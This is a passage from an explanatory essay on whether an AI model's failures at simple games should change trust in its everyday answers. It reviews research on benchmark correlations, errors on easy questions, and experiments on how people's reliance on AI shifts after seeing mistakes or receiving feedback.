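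Other studies found less unity among models' abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, needed three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a method closely related to factor analysis and found one component that accounted for about half the variation. A much smaller second component separated models that are good at acting on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which sat at one end of this second component.

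Games seem to fit the general pattern, at least partly. Epoch AI's analysis includes Balrog, a set of games that includes the dungeon crawler NetHack, and Balrog's weight in the main component is about as large as those of the coding and science tests. Rada and Lisý's figures also support this, on a small scale. The three models that made the most poor moves at tic-tac-toe (GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 mini) also made the most at Nim, in the same order, and the other three smaller models played Nim perfectly.

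A correlation translates roughly into a likelihood ratio. Assume that scores on two tests follow a joint bell curve, and say that a model fails a test if it lands in the lower half. A model then lands in the same half on both tests with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. When r is 0.73, this comes to 76%, so failing one test multiplies the odds of failing the other by 76 ÷ 24, or about 3.2. These are the ratios for several published correlations:

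| Tests compared | Correlation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, models from March 2023 to March 2024 (Krakauer) | 0.90 | 6.0 |
| Seventeen benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| Nineteen reasoning and language tasks (Kearns) | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| The same tasks after allowing for model size (Kearns) | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Four benchmarks, models since September 2024 (Krakauer) | 0.43 | 1.8 |
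| A picture puzzle and average benchmark score (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 0.09 | 1.1 |

The invented ratio of 1.6 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35, a little below most of those in the table. None of the table's tests is a board game, and the ratio for a game and a letter could well be lower.

The higher correlations are also due in large part to the mix of models. Later models are generally better than early ones across tasks, so a study that pools them finds strong correlations even if scores on different tasks are unrelated among models of the same age. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figure of 0.73. Krakauer split the models by period and found that the average correlation between four benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43 once models that reason step by step arrived. The last group contains only four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

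Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford thesis, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. After removing what size alone predicts, Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still a real link. But a user who knows that a model is large and recent already has much of the information that a game could provide.

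Epoch AI asks whether the general factor is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a weakness on one task suggests possible weaknesses on all the others. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but a lost game would mean different things. Companies don't market models on their skill at tic-tac-toe, so in the contingent case a bad result might show only that nobody had trained the model for the game. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view, on evidence that it admits is not very strong.

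Factor analysis compares models with one another. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower at Connect Four than at summarising, the correlation between the two scores would be 1, but all the models might still summarise well. A general factor is therefore a reason to prefer the model that plays better, other things being equal, but it doesn't show that a model that plays badly will make many mistakes on a letter.

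### Errors on easy questions

People who see a model lose at tic-tac-toe tend to think that if it can't do something so easy, it can't do anything harder. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this is true. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of question, from addition and anagrams to practical tasks such as reformatting data. They asked each question in 15 wordings and rated its difficulty by how many people would be expected to get it wrong.

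In almost every case, the models got a smaller share of questions right as the questions got harder for people. But they still made mistakes on easy ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on even the simplest questions. Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which a user could rely on a model to make no mistakes.

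This weakens the argument from games as much as it helps it. It confirms that a strong model can fail at something trivial and still succeed on harder questions. The study covered models from 2020 to 2023 and left out those that use tools or elaborate reasoning methods. Models seem to have gained at least one error-free area since then, because the three strongest that Rada and Lisý tested played Nim optimally.

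Several of the same researchers then tried to predict success question by question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above and measures how much the question requires of something such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of social science. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets about half the questions right. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability.

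The researchers rated 16,108 questions and trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which ones each of 15 models would answer correctly. When the program compared a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task absent from its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score would be no better than guessing, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

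The demands of a task are a better guide to how a model will do than whether the task looks easy. If a model fails a game because the game demands more spatial reasoning than it can manage, the failure is relevant to other spatial tasks but not to a question with no spatial content. The method is weaker for games, though, because the battery contains few tasks in which the situation changes as the model acts. The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, was also among the harder to predict on new benchmarks, at 71%.

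### The best case for the argument from games

A single real failure is enough to refute some claims. If a model misses an open threat at tic-tac-toe, the claim that it can handle any small problem with clear rules is false. A user who relied on that claim, perhaps because the model had won a mathematics medal, needs another reason to trust it with a new task, such as a good record on that task.

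The argument is also fairly persuasive for tasks with the same demands as the game. A player has to follow a position that changes with every move and think several steps ahead. Haznitrama and colleagues tested the first demand more directly, with a search game that psychologists use. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it yet. A good player never reopens an empty box until the token has moved. The prompt gave the models the full record of past moves, so they had nothing to memorise.

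People who played without a record scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and those who had one scored 0.98, which suggests that most of their difficulty was remembering. The models had the record and still made mistakes, especially when they saw the boxes as a picture. In text, the best models did as well as people or better, but some models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. The weaker models often chose boxes that didn't exist, while the stronger ones more often reopened boxes they could have ruled out from their own record.

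Kearns found signs that tracking is a somewhat separate ability. In "tracking shuffled objects", one of the hardest of the 19 tasks, a model reads about several people swapping things and has to work out who ends up with what. In a standard factor analysis, this task belonged mainly to the second factor rather than the dominant one. If tracking is partly separate, a failure at it is stronger evidence about other tracking tasks than about other kinds of task.

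There is still little evidence that a model's performance on one task predicts its performance on a similar one, since tasks that look alike can be hard for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues paired each of their tests with an outside benchmark that seemed to require the same ability. Scores on the picture puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, though across only six models. The correlation was 0.43 between the box search and a long reading task, and 0.24 between a card-sorting test and a test of switching between tasks. With ten models, both of the lower correlations could easily be due to chance.

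### The best case against it

Someone can fail at a task they are able to do. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. Someone who stumbles over a tongue-twister still knows the language. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines often forget this distinction and attribute a failure to a missing ability when an awkward test caused it. Firestone draws examples from image recognition and recommends testing people and machines under the same constraints.

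Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) apply the point to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*. They criticise the assumption that a model's failure at a task designed for people always shows a lack of competence. A competent model may fail because the instructions are confusing, it has too little room to write out its working, or another internal process interferes.

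Some of the test results fit this well. In the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text contained no new information. Two readers of *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* saw something similar when they put Gary Smith's question about a rotated board to the same model, o3-mini. For one reader, the model kept answering that the rotated game was different, even after the reader pointed out that the numbered squares matched. When the reader then asked for a winning line that counted in only one of the games, it worked through the lines correctly. For the other reader, it answered at once that the rotation made no strategic difference.

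Whether a model has an ability matters less to a user than to a scientist, because the user gets only the performance. If a model can plan a delivery route but plans it badly one time in five, the van goes to the wrong place one time in five. Inconsistency can itself be the problem. *Beyond accuracy*, a medical-education study, ran twelve models three times each on the same assessment work, and several did excellent work on one run and failed completely on another.

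A user can apply this distinction by asking whether the obstacle in the game is also present in their own work. If a model lost because the tester allowed only a row and a column as an answer, the result has little bearing on writing a letter, which the model can do without that limit. If it lost because it was running on a fast setting that the user also uses, the result is more relevant.

A stronger objection is that many models no longer have to play games themselves. A model that can run code can write a program that never makes a poor move at tic-tac-toe, even if the model plays badly unaided. Rada and Lisý mention research that applies this approach more generally, in which the model writes code describing how a game works and a separate planning program chooses the moves.

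This addresses the worry only for work that a program can do, and no short program can decide which points in a report matter most. The tool also has to be available, and the model has to use it when it should. The model may answer an ordinary request to arrange tomorrow's meetings without running a program.

### Four everyday uses compared

The four uses below differ widely in what they share with a board game. The entries are judgements, and a particular summary or schedule may be easier or harder than its row indicates.

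| Task | All the facts in the prompt? | Changing state to track? | Steps that depend on earlier ones? | Specialist knowledge? | Could a program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Summarising a report | Yes | Little | Few | Some | No |
| Scheduling | Usually | Yes | Many | Little | Often |
| Writing a spreadsheet formula | Usually | Little | Some | Functions and syntax | The formula is one |
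| Answering a medical question | Rarely | Sometimes | Some | A lot | Rarely |

Scheduling is the task closest to a game. In one of the practical tasks in the 2024 *Nature* study, the model gets a conference agenda with keynote talks at 9:15 and 14:30, and has to cut 15 minutes from each so that the day ends sooner. Everything between the two talks should start 15 minutes earlier, and everything after the second should start 30 minutes earlier, so the closing remarks move from 17:45 to 17:15. A model that takes 15 minutes off every later item makes mistakes only after the second talk. To avoid them, it has to keep track of the total time cut, much as a player has to keep track of the board. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 for a lost game seems reasonable here, though that is a guess. It should be lower if the model can use a program to do the arithmetic.

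Summarising has less in common with a game, because the text stays the same while the model reads it and there is no opponent to anticipate. But both require the model to notice what is plainly there. In another task from the same study, the model has to list a patient's prescribed drugs alphabetically. The note also mentions metformin, which once caused the patient a life-threatening reaction, and a careless list would include it. If a model lost at tic-tac-toe because it misread the board, that is some reason to check its summaries for misreadings, but a failure to look two moves ahead has little to do with summarising.

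A spreadsheet formula requires exact logic, as a game does. For example, a formula that adds up overdue invoices but leaves out disputed ones has to apply both conditions to every row. But the model only has to write the formula, and the spreadsheet applies it. Models can be much better at writing rules than at applying them move by move, which is why a model can write a working game that it plays badly. A lost game is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can write a correct formula. The user can test the formula on a few rows where the answer is known.

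Medical questions depend mostly on knowledge, and often on facts about the patient that the prompt leaves out. The ADeLe results suggest that knowledge and reasoning improve for different reasons. Models' scores on the knowledge scales depended mainly on their size, while their scores for logical and quantitative reasoning rose when they wrote out their steps. A small model that reasons at length might play tic-tac-toe perfectly and still not know that two drugs interact. For a factual question like this, how a model does at games should barely change a user's trust in its answer. A record of failing at games should lower trust somewhat when a case unfolds over several days, because the model has to keep track of a changing situation and revise the list of likely causes as each test result arrives.

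## How people change their trust after seeing an AI make mistakes

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a lost game should change a user's trust, but only experiments can show how much it actually does. In two psychology experiments from 2006, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid that sometimes erred. People whose aid had failed on easy trials also trusted it less on difficult ones. They overruled it on difficult trials more often than people whose aid had failed only on those trials, and their own results suffered. Whether the aid missed real targets or raised false alarms made little difference.

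Users who doubt a language model's answers because it fails simple games are reasoning from a mistake on an easy task to doubt about a harder one, as participants did in the 2006 experiments. This left the participants worse off, because they rejected help on the trials where they most needed it.

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reported 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on how people react when AI fails in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the new hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong. On a 7-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and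 4.84 for the person.

The half-point difference is modest, but it appeared again among people who worked in technology and among people who scored well on a quiz about AI. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that the algorithms in question had little in common, the effect disappeared.

None of these systems was a language model. Companies build language models in similar enough ways that some generalising from one to another is reasonable. But a person who trusts Gemini 3.1 Pro less after hearing that "AI can't play tic-tac-toe" makes the mistake that Longoni and colleagues describe, because that model never lost to a perfect opponent.

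### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that easy mistakes damage trust so much because people judge AI the way they judge one another. People assume that what is hard or easy for a person is also hard or easy for an AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection.

The theory starts from what they call the ability model, which resembles the models that testing agencies use to score exams. Each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each question has a single level of difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that failing an easier question is a stronger sign of low ability, and that passing a harder question is a stronger sign of high ability. These invented figures for two students show how that works:

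| Question | Strong student fails | Weak student fails | A failure favours "weak" by | A pass favours "strong" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 12% | 6.0 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Hard | 50% | 88% | 1.8 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

The last two columns are likelihood ratios, as in the previous section. A teacher has good reason to worry when a student misses the easy question, because strong students almost never miss it, but much less reason when a student misses the hard one.

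This reasoning is sound for students. It goes wrong for an AI when the person uses the wrong scale of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that someone perceives as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, λ (lambda), ranges from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 1 judges the AI entirely by what people find hard. Suppose an AI fails 20% of the questions that people find easy and 20% of those they find hard. Both kinds are equally difficult for this AI, so failing an easy question is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, but a person who projects will treat it as much worse.

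To test whether ChatGPT 3.5 struggled with the same questions as people, Dreyfuss and Raux gave it 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions in August 2023. The questions came from TIMSS, an international school test, and ranged from fourth grade to the end of high school. Adults recruited online answered the same questions, and the share who got a question wrong served as its difficulty. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so its results had essentially no correlation with how hard the questions were for people.

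That result comes from one old model on one kind of question, and Dreyfuss and Raux say they don't offer it as a general fact about AI. It doesn't hold in general, since the models in the 2024 *Nature* study generally did worse on questions that people find harder. How hard people find a question is therefore a fair rough guide to how well many models will do on many tasks, but a poor guide to when they will make surprising mistakes on easy questions.

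### What one failure did to people's estimates

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Participants earned a little money for accurate estimates.

On average, people estimated that ChatGPT had an 80% chance of answering correctly, which is almost exactly right. But they trusted it too much on fourth-grade arithmetic and too little on high-school algebra. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was close to 82% throughout.

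Next, each participant saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and revised an estimate of how it would do on a different, hard question. As the theory predicts, estimates fell further after ChatGPT failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, but the published regression implies a difference of only about 5 percentage points. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT answered correctly. Getting a hard question right raised estimates by about 13 points more than getting an easy one right.

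If people react to news as participants did in the experiment, the difficulty of an olympiad problem may raise trust in a model more than the easiness of tic-tac-toe lowers it. However, the experiment was about mathematics questions, which are more like each other than like a board game.

### Delegating everything or nothing

Projection can make people trust an AI less, but it can also make them trust it with too much, because someone who thinks of an AI as having a single general ability finds it hard to use it for only part of a job.

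Suppose a manager gives an AI the difficult half of the work. If the AI does better than the staff, a manager using the ability model concludes that it has more ability and must be better at the easy half too, and hands over everything. If the AI does worse, the manager concludes that it has less ability and takes all the work back. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that splitting the work is never a stable outcome for a person who projects fully, even when splitting is best.

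Delegating nothing to the AI is always a stable choice, because a manager who never uses it never sees how it performs and so has no evidence to correct a belief that it is useless. The same could happen to someone who gives up on a chatbot after it loses a game.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants worked through 60 problems, assigning each to a person or the AI and seeing whether the answer was correct. Finally, they decided who should do ten problems of each kind.

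The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Giving the AI every problem would produce 13.2, and giving people every problem would produce 10.1. Handing everything to the AI was therefore a fairly small mistake, with an average loss of 1.2 correct answers.

Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as though someone were typing them. The others saw a nameless "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. More of the black-box group made the best choice (73% against 55%). Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that human-like features encourage people to project human patterns of ability onto the AI.

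These percentages come from only 59 people in one group and 58 in the other. An earlier, larger sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but people didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample hadn't realised which problems were harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first result. The over-adoption finding is safer because it appeared in both samples.

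Even in the better group, about a quarter of the participants did not make the best choice after 60 rounds in which they saw every result. Most chatbot users never get nearly that much practice with known results.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on ParentData, a website for parents. Dewey summarised books and articles into a set of questions and answers, which staff checked. When a parent asks something, Dewey finds the closest matching question in that set and shows its answer instead of writing a new one. If it picks the wrong match, the parent gets good advice, but on a different question.

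Some of these mistakes look more sensible than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back, or a comparison of baby-food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person who misheard the question could conceivably give the first.

Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child, or were trying for one. Everyone read three good answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones, and the groups differed only in how reasonable the useless answers were.

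Trust fell in both groups, and the drop was 75% larger among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot link, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in link choices.

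This experiment shows that people punish an error for looking strange as well as for being useless. A model that plays in an occupied square or misses an open row of two looks strange because hardly any adult would do that. The experiment doesn't show that failing an easy task drives users away, because it varied how human a mistake looked and held the difficulty of the task constant.

Dewey's answers were mostly useful, so the parents who turned away from it probably lost something, but they had seen only five answers to judge it by. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because a person who knows little about an AI needs some starting point, and human performance is the pattern everyone knows best. Someone who judged every task separately would avoid the error but would need far more experience to learn anything.

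### When easy errors did no special damage

A more recent experiment did not find the expected effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched it attempt ten diagrams, the simplest with three boxes in a row and the most complex with seven boxes and a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

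Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid what the chance is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 80% of the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 40 cents.

People bid less after seeing more errors, with an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the errors were on hardly mattered. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing them on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

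The bids also fell much less than the tool's success rate warranted. People who had just watched the tool make five errors bid only 6 cents less than people who had watched it make one, although the drop in its success rate from 90% to 50% should have cut the value of using it by 20 cents. Part of the reason may be that participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

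Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reaction to an error depends on whether the pattern of errors fits what they expect and whether they can see that pattern clearly. A pocket calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, but people understand what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the tasks ran in order of difficulty, or in reverse order, and participants saw a summary of the results before they bid. Someone who noticed that the tool got only the simplest diagrams wrong could predict its behaviour, even though that behaviour was odd.

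The diagrams may also have differed too little in difficulty. A diagram of seven boxes takes longer to draw than one of three, but most adults could manage both, so a mistake on the smaller one may not have seemed much sillier. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, compared questions that about 9% of people got wrong with questions that 77% got wrong.

A third possibility is that the two experiments agree better than they appear to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy failure lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a hard one. On a 50-cent reward, 5 points is worth 2.5 cents. The gap in bids in the other experiment was between 1 and 2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2 cents either way, so it is consistent with an effect of that size.

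Participants answered survey questions about AI in general, such as whether it made them more productive, before and after the task. Their opinions fell slightly further after easy errors than after hard ones, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction. An exploratory analysis also suggested that easy errors did lower bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps the others were less surprised because they had already heard that AI makes silly mistakes.

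Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than the 2006 result suggests. Errors on easy tasks probably reduce trust in an AI more than other errors do, but the difference is small, and it may disappear when people can see where the errors occur.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A user's trust in a model also determines what they ask it to do, and so which of its mistakes they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* using what they call the human generalization function. It takes a question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

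Researchers measured how people's trust changes by asking them to estimate whether a language model would get a question right, showing them how a model had answered a different question, and asking for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how well it would answer the other. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy didn't change how good they thought it was at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues had to train a program to pick out promising pairs during the survey to find enough cases where people changed their estimate. Many people may therefore trust a model to write letters just as much after seeing it lose a game.

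People were more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. The program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgements estimated the chances at 46% and 32%. It also reproduced the pattern in the ability model. If an AI correctly answered a basic question about colour, people were unlikely to revise their view of how it would do on complex chemistry, but they were more likely to if it got the colour question wrong.

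People can also generalise too much from success, so a better model can give worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and uses it only for that. The same user sees the second handle advanced problems and gives it all three kinds. If the user asks it equal numbers of each, it gets only two-thirds of them right, while the first model gets all its questions right.

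The second model is still more useful overall, since it answers the multivariable questions that users never ask the first. But where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as in medicine, the user would have been safer with the first, weaker model.

Real models have given people reasons for this kind of overconfidence. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked some football players as they swapped positions. People who saw this expected it to solve a second problem with almost the same wording, but it failed. Even if tracking is a partly separate ability, this example shows that success on one tracking problem may guarantee very little about success on a nearly identical one.

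Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's beliefs about each model matched its answers. When users relied on a model they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When users required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

The reversal rests on a difference of only 0.013, which may well be noise, because the scores come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and a program's predictions of what people would believe. The scores are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4 did worse on the questions people choose to give it, though the calculus example proves that this can happen with a stronger model.

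### Trust with and without feedback

In most of these experiments, people knew for certain whether the AI had been right, but ordinary users often don't. Researchers use the term "ground-truth feedback" for finding out whether an answer was correct after acting on it. A set of experiments published in 2026 shows what happens without it.

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The questions were hard enough that students did no better than chance.

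Each participant first answered all the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The experimenters had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The figures below are the percentages of participants who adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation:

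| Experiment | Participant's view before the last chat | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 4 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90 | 55 | not tested |

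People relied less on assistants that had misled them, but only if they got feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 89% of people in the second experiment, while one with a perfect record persuaded 90%. In the third, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded more people, 48% against 38%, though that gap could be chance.

The 67% in the third experiment is the share of people who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after a previously reliable assistant argued for it. They had started out 95% confident, on average, in the correct answer. The assistant's record gave them good reason to trust it, but didn't guarantee that its next answer would be right.

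In the first experiment, participants who had seen an assistant give four answers, all confirmed wrong, rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about. They probably did so because they had no better idea of the answer.

People without feedback often resisted false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded 81% of them when it argued for the right answer, but only 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Even so, they didn't come to distrust the assistant that kept making false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

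Jones and colleagues argue that people start out trusting language models and lose that trust only when they see proof of errors. In their fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. GPT-5's later success rate depended heavily on its record, at 90% after four right answers and 55% after two, while the human advisers' rate barely changed.

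Feedback seems to build trust as well as reduce it, so the claim that trust is only ever lost is a bit too strong. In the third experiment, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of people who had seen that record confirmed, but only 38% of people who hadn't.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of a correct answer. People who said they enjoy thinking hard about problems were slightly harder to persuade.

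### How far those results extend to ordinary use

Ordinary assistants aren't wrong every time, and developers don't tell them to argue for wrong answers. A model that errs by accident may hedge or contradict itself, which would give the user some warning. The experimenters explicitly allowed their assistants to produce false information, and a model instructed this way may defend a deliberate error more skilfully than an accidental one.

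The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university who weren't paid for right answers. People with their own money or health at stake might think harder. The fourth experiment included a wider range of adults and confirmed that feedback works for them. But everyone in it received feedback, so it can't show whether older or more varied adults would also ignore a bad record without it.

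Five short conversations in one sitting also poorly represent a year of using a chatbot. Over a year, people pick up indirect evidence of its mistakes, such as a colleague's objection or the discovery that a restaurant it recommended closed long ago. Participants in the experiments either learned whether each answer was correct or got no feedback at all, whereas most people get some feedback.

Other features of the design are quite realistic. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they rarely have correct answers to check its replies against. The assistant that was right half the time is closer to a real model than the one that was always wrong, and people followed it 88% of the time when they got no feedback.

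### One lost game and many unchecked answers

A lost game may be the only chatbot mistake that a user ever sees for certain. Someone might watch a chatbot lose at tic-tac-toe and, over the following week, ask it about a pension, a rash and an awkward email to a neighbour. Nobody could dispute the result of the game. It may take twenty years to find out whether the pension answer was right. The rash will probably clear up whatever the advice was, and the neighbour's reply will depend on much more than the wording of the email.

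None of these researchers tracked whether people who saw a model fail a game then trusted it less on everyday questions, so we can only infer the effect. One likely outcome is that little changes, and a person might tell friends that the chatbot is hopeless at games but still take its advice on their pension. Vafa and colleagues found that most observations don't change beliefs about unrelated questions, and the participants who rated an assistant 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it show that a low opinion can have little effect on whether people take advice.

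The person may also do the opposite and give up on the chatbot altogether, as some parents apparently did with Dewey after two strange answers. If its advice on pensions was good, they will never find out, because they have stopped asking. Their distrust persists because it keeps them from the experience that could correct it, so Dreyfuss and Raux's result about giving an AI nothing applies directly here.

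In both cases the person's trust in the pension answer has little to do with how often the chatbot is right about pensions. Longer use won't necessarily fix this. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback relied on the assistant about as much in later conversations as in earlier ones, however bad its record. Someone who has accepted two hundred answers without discovering an error may conclude that the chatbot is reliable, even though they could have missed errors. The wording and length of the answers can strengthen that impression.

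Users also notice some mistakes more easily than others. A broken spreadsheet formula shows an error, and a wrong train time makes the user miss the train, but a summary that omits an important condition looks as complete as one that includes it. Users therefore learn most about a model on tasks where its mistakes are obvious, and may extend that trust to tasks where they would never notice a mistake. Someone whose formulas always work has good evidence that the model can write formulas, but may come to believe that it is generally competent, including at reading contracts.

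The remedies that worked in these experiments all gave people more specific information. Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms differed from one another. Anthis and colleagues arranged the tasks so that anyone could see where the tool failed. The psychologists who ran the 2006 experiments recommended telling operators exactly what an automated aid couldn't do. By that standard, a warning that a model sometimes quotes last year's contribution limits would be much more useful to someone with a pension question than a warning that it lost at tic-tac-toe.

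## Why fluent wrong answers are accepted

Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback relied on a consistently wrong assistant about as much as on one that was always right. Without feedback, people have little except the text to judge an answer by. Fluency, meaning how smooth, well organised and assured a text reads, is a reasonable guide with human writers, because few people can write two clear, detailed paragraphs about a drug interaction they know nothing about. If people who understand the subject produce such an account 80% of the time and people who don't produce one 20% of the time, a polished account multiplies the odds that its writer understands the subject by four.

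A language model writes about as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. If 99% of its correct answers and 98% of its wrong ones read smoothly, smoothness favours a correct answer by only 1.01 to 1. A reader used to human writers may still treat smoothness as stronger evidence, favouring a correct answer by about 4 to 1. If that reader starts out expecting the model to be right 70% of the time, they will then be about 90% sure of every smooth answer, including the wrong ones.

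These figures are invented, but many people suspect the mechanism is real. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other marks of expertise that models reproduce, such as citations and assertive phrasing, and suggests that users mistake polish for reliability.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

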